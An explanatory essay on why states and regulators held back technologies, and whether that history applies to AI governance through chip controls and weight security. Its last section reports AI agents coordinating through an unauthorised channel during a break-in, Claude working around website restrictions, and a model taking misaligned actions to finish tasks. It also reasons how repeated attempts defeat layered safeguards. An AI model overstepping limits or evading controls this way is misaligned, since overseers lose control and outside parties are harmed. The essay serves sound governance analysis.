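Maas's survey in Verfassungsblog starts instead with technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons known as "death dust". Treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam War era. Edward Teller planned a 10-gigaton bomb, with about 670,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, but nobody built it. The United States also abandoned Project Westford, a plan to put half a billion copper needles into orbit to protect its radio communications.

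Maas argues that people forget such cases and misread the ones they notice. They tend to assume that the technology could never have worked and that the state would otherwise have raced for it. This makes the theory that states always race very hard to refute, because any example of restraint is taken as an example of a bad technology.

He does not claim that most of these decisions were wise. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive as well as risky, and a Soviet committee cancelled an early national computer network. Only a few cases of restraint seem to have come from real concern about risks, treaties, reputation or public pressure. He concludes that the record is imperfect, but better than one would predict from rational self-interest and often better than people expected at the time.

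Neither Maas nor Suleyman can say how often containment fails, because Suleyman collected technologies that spread, Maas collected ones that did not, and nobody has a complete list of the technologies that people could have built. Maas's cases show that containment is possible, but they are much weaker evidence about how often it works. They also provide little evidence about builders who restrain themselves, because governments made most of the decisions.

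### Valuable technologies that outsiders held back

A sceptic could answer that people give up only technologies they don't much want. The research group AI Impacts looked for cases in which somebody had a strong incentive to go ahead. The group's *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws on three case studies by its researcher Jeffrey Heninger.

| Technology | Estimated value forgone | Who held it back |
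|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering: cooling the planet on purpose, for example by spreading particles in the upper atmosphere | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion | Climate scientists and activists, who prevented even most research |
| Nuclear power | In some countries, tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year | Legislators, regulators and public opposition |
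| Human challenge trials: infecting volunteers on purpose to test a vaccine | For covid vaccines, more than a month's delay, many thousands of lives, and billions or trillions of dollars | Medical ethics, enforced by review boards |

These figures are rough. A bigger problem, according to AI Impacts, is that it is unclear who could have captured the value, so the temptation might have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. For example, geoengineering would return $100 for every dollar spent at the less favourable end of both ranges, but a country that paid the whole $10 billion and received 1% of the $1 trillion benefit would only break even. Similarly, vaccine makers might not have earned much more by finishing two months earlier. AI Impacts considers this uncertainty about who would benefit the best reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation.

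Most of the restraint came from outside the organisations that would have built or sold the technology. Climate scientists are a partial exception, because they would have done the research. Regulators have different incentives from builders, because they are blamed for approving something that goes wrong but get little credit for approving something that goes well. This pushes them towards caution, sometimes too much of it, and a limit can last for decades while doing more harm than good. AI Impacts says that safety oversight has made American nuclear plants about ten times as expensive to build, and that public support for the present rules is a grave mistake.

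An AI company that judges its own models has nearly the opposite incentive, because it earns the revenue from a release but shares the harm with everyone else. Anthropic was both the seller and the main judge when it decided in June 2026 that its filters were good enough.

The studies also show that a limit can prolong itself by blocking the research needed to judge whether it is necessary. Opponents of geoengineering experiments pointed out that nobody had shown the experiments to be safe, but the evidence was missing partly because of their opposition. Fredrickson worried about the same problem with the early rules on recombinant DNA. Informal limits can collapse quickly, however. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold within two years.

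### Why the lessons may not carry over to AI

Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for governing AI. Critics of the comparison object that a nuclear weapon has one purpose while AI has thousands, that private companies lead AI whereas states took over nuclear technology early, and that no event like Hiroshima has persuaded governments to agree on the danger of AI. Hatz replies that even a loose analogy can supply concepts, help people avoid plans that failed, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. It can also be useful by showing that a nuclear institution would not work for AI.

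That is a fair defence of studying the cases, but we can't calculate odds from them. If two of fifteen past limits ended because of defectors, it doesn't follow that an AI limit has a 13% chance of ending that way.

The largest difference between AI and the earlier technologies is probably commercial. Maas finds that past restraint was easier when a technology needed a long development programme with an uncertain payoff and nothing to sell along the way, when a single institution owned it, or when the public disliked it. He thinks these features are weaker or absent in AI. AI companies can sell every intermediate model, so each step towards a more dangerous system helps pay for the next. AI Impacts also expects AI's value to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering. Its main reason for doubting that a technology is tempting therefore doesn't apply to AI, and restraint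 looks harder.

AI does have a physical bottleneck in its chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by researchers at MIRI, argues that governments could verify a halt because frontier development needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. The proposed agreement would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, to be kept in a monitored facility. The paper also estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

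Some of the works Hatz reviewed compare chips with uranium, but one of them notes that chips are not radioactive, so inspectors would have more trouble finding them. Chips may also become less of a bottleneck as training methods improve. Suppose a model needs 16,000 chips today and better methods halve that number every year. After ten years it would need about 16. A fixed limit on the number of chips would then no longer stop anyone from training it, so governments would have to keep lowering the limit and also restrict some research, as the MIRI proposal does.

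Controls on chips also do little once a model's weights have leaked, as LLaMA's did. Unlike a stolen warhead, stolen weights can be copied any number of times. Hatz notes that released weights have no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine hardware controls, although the scarcity of chips would still limit how many copies anyone could run.

Even nuclear power's success rate might be too low for AI. AI Impacts observes that the risks of most past technologies grew with the amount people built, so two power plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one. If a single AI system could endanger the world, a limit that most developers obeyed would not be enough.

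### AI agents can act against a limit

The limits in the table restrict people. Unlike uranium or engineered bacteria, an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself over many steps, can sometimes look for a way round a rule. Suleyman and Bhaskar include autonomy among the four features that they think make the new technologies harder to contain.

This has already happened on a small scale. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the break-in at Hugging Face and found that OpenAI's agents had coordinated for several days through an unauthorised channel. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases of Claude working around restrictions on real websites. Anthropic considered the effects minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the security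 incidents it had reported earlier in the year.

An AI agent can cause trouble by breaking a limit that gets in the way of its task, even if it has no wish to escape human control. In a risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it did not believe the model had dangerous coherent goals, but that it had seen the model willing to take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks.

This weakens a calculation that worked well for the biologists. Microbes escape by accident, so the biologists could combine a secure laboratory with weakened bacteria and multiply the two small chances of failure. If two safeguards each fail independently once in 100 attempts, both will fail together about once in 10,000. An agent that can try 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting past both at least once, and a better chance if it learns from its failures.

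It also changes what a builder can achieve by withholding a technology. The physicists' unpublished papers could not do anything on their own, but a company that withholds an AI model from the public usually keeps testing it and using it for its own work. The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents happened during that kind of use.
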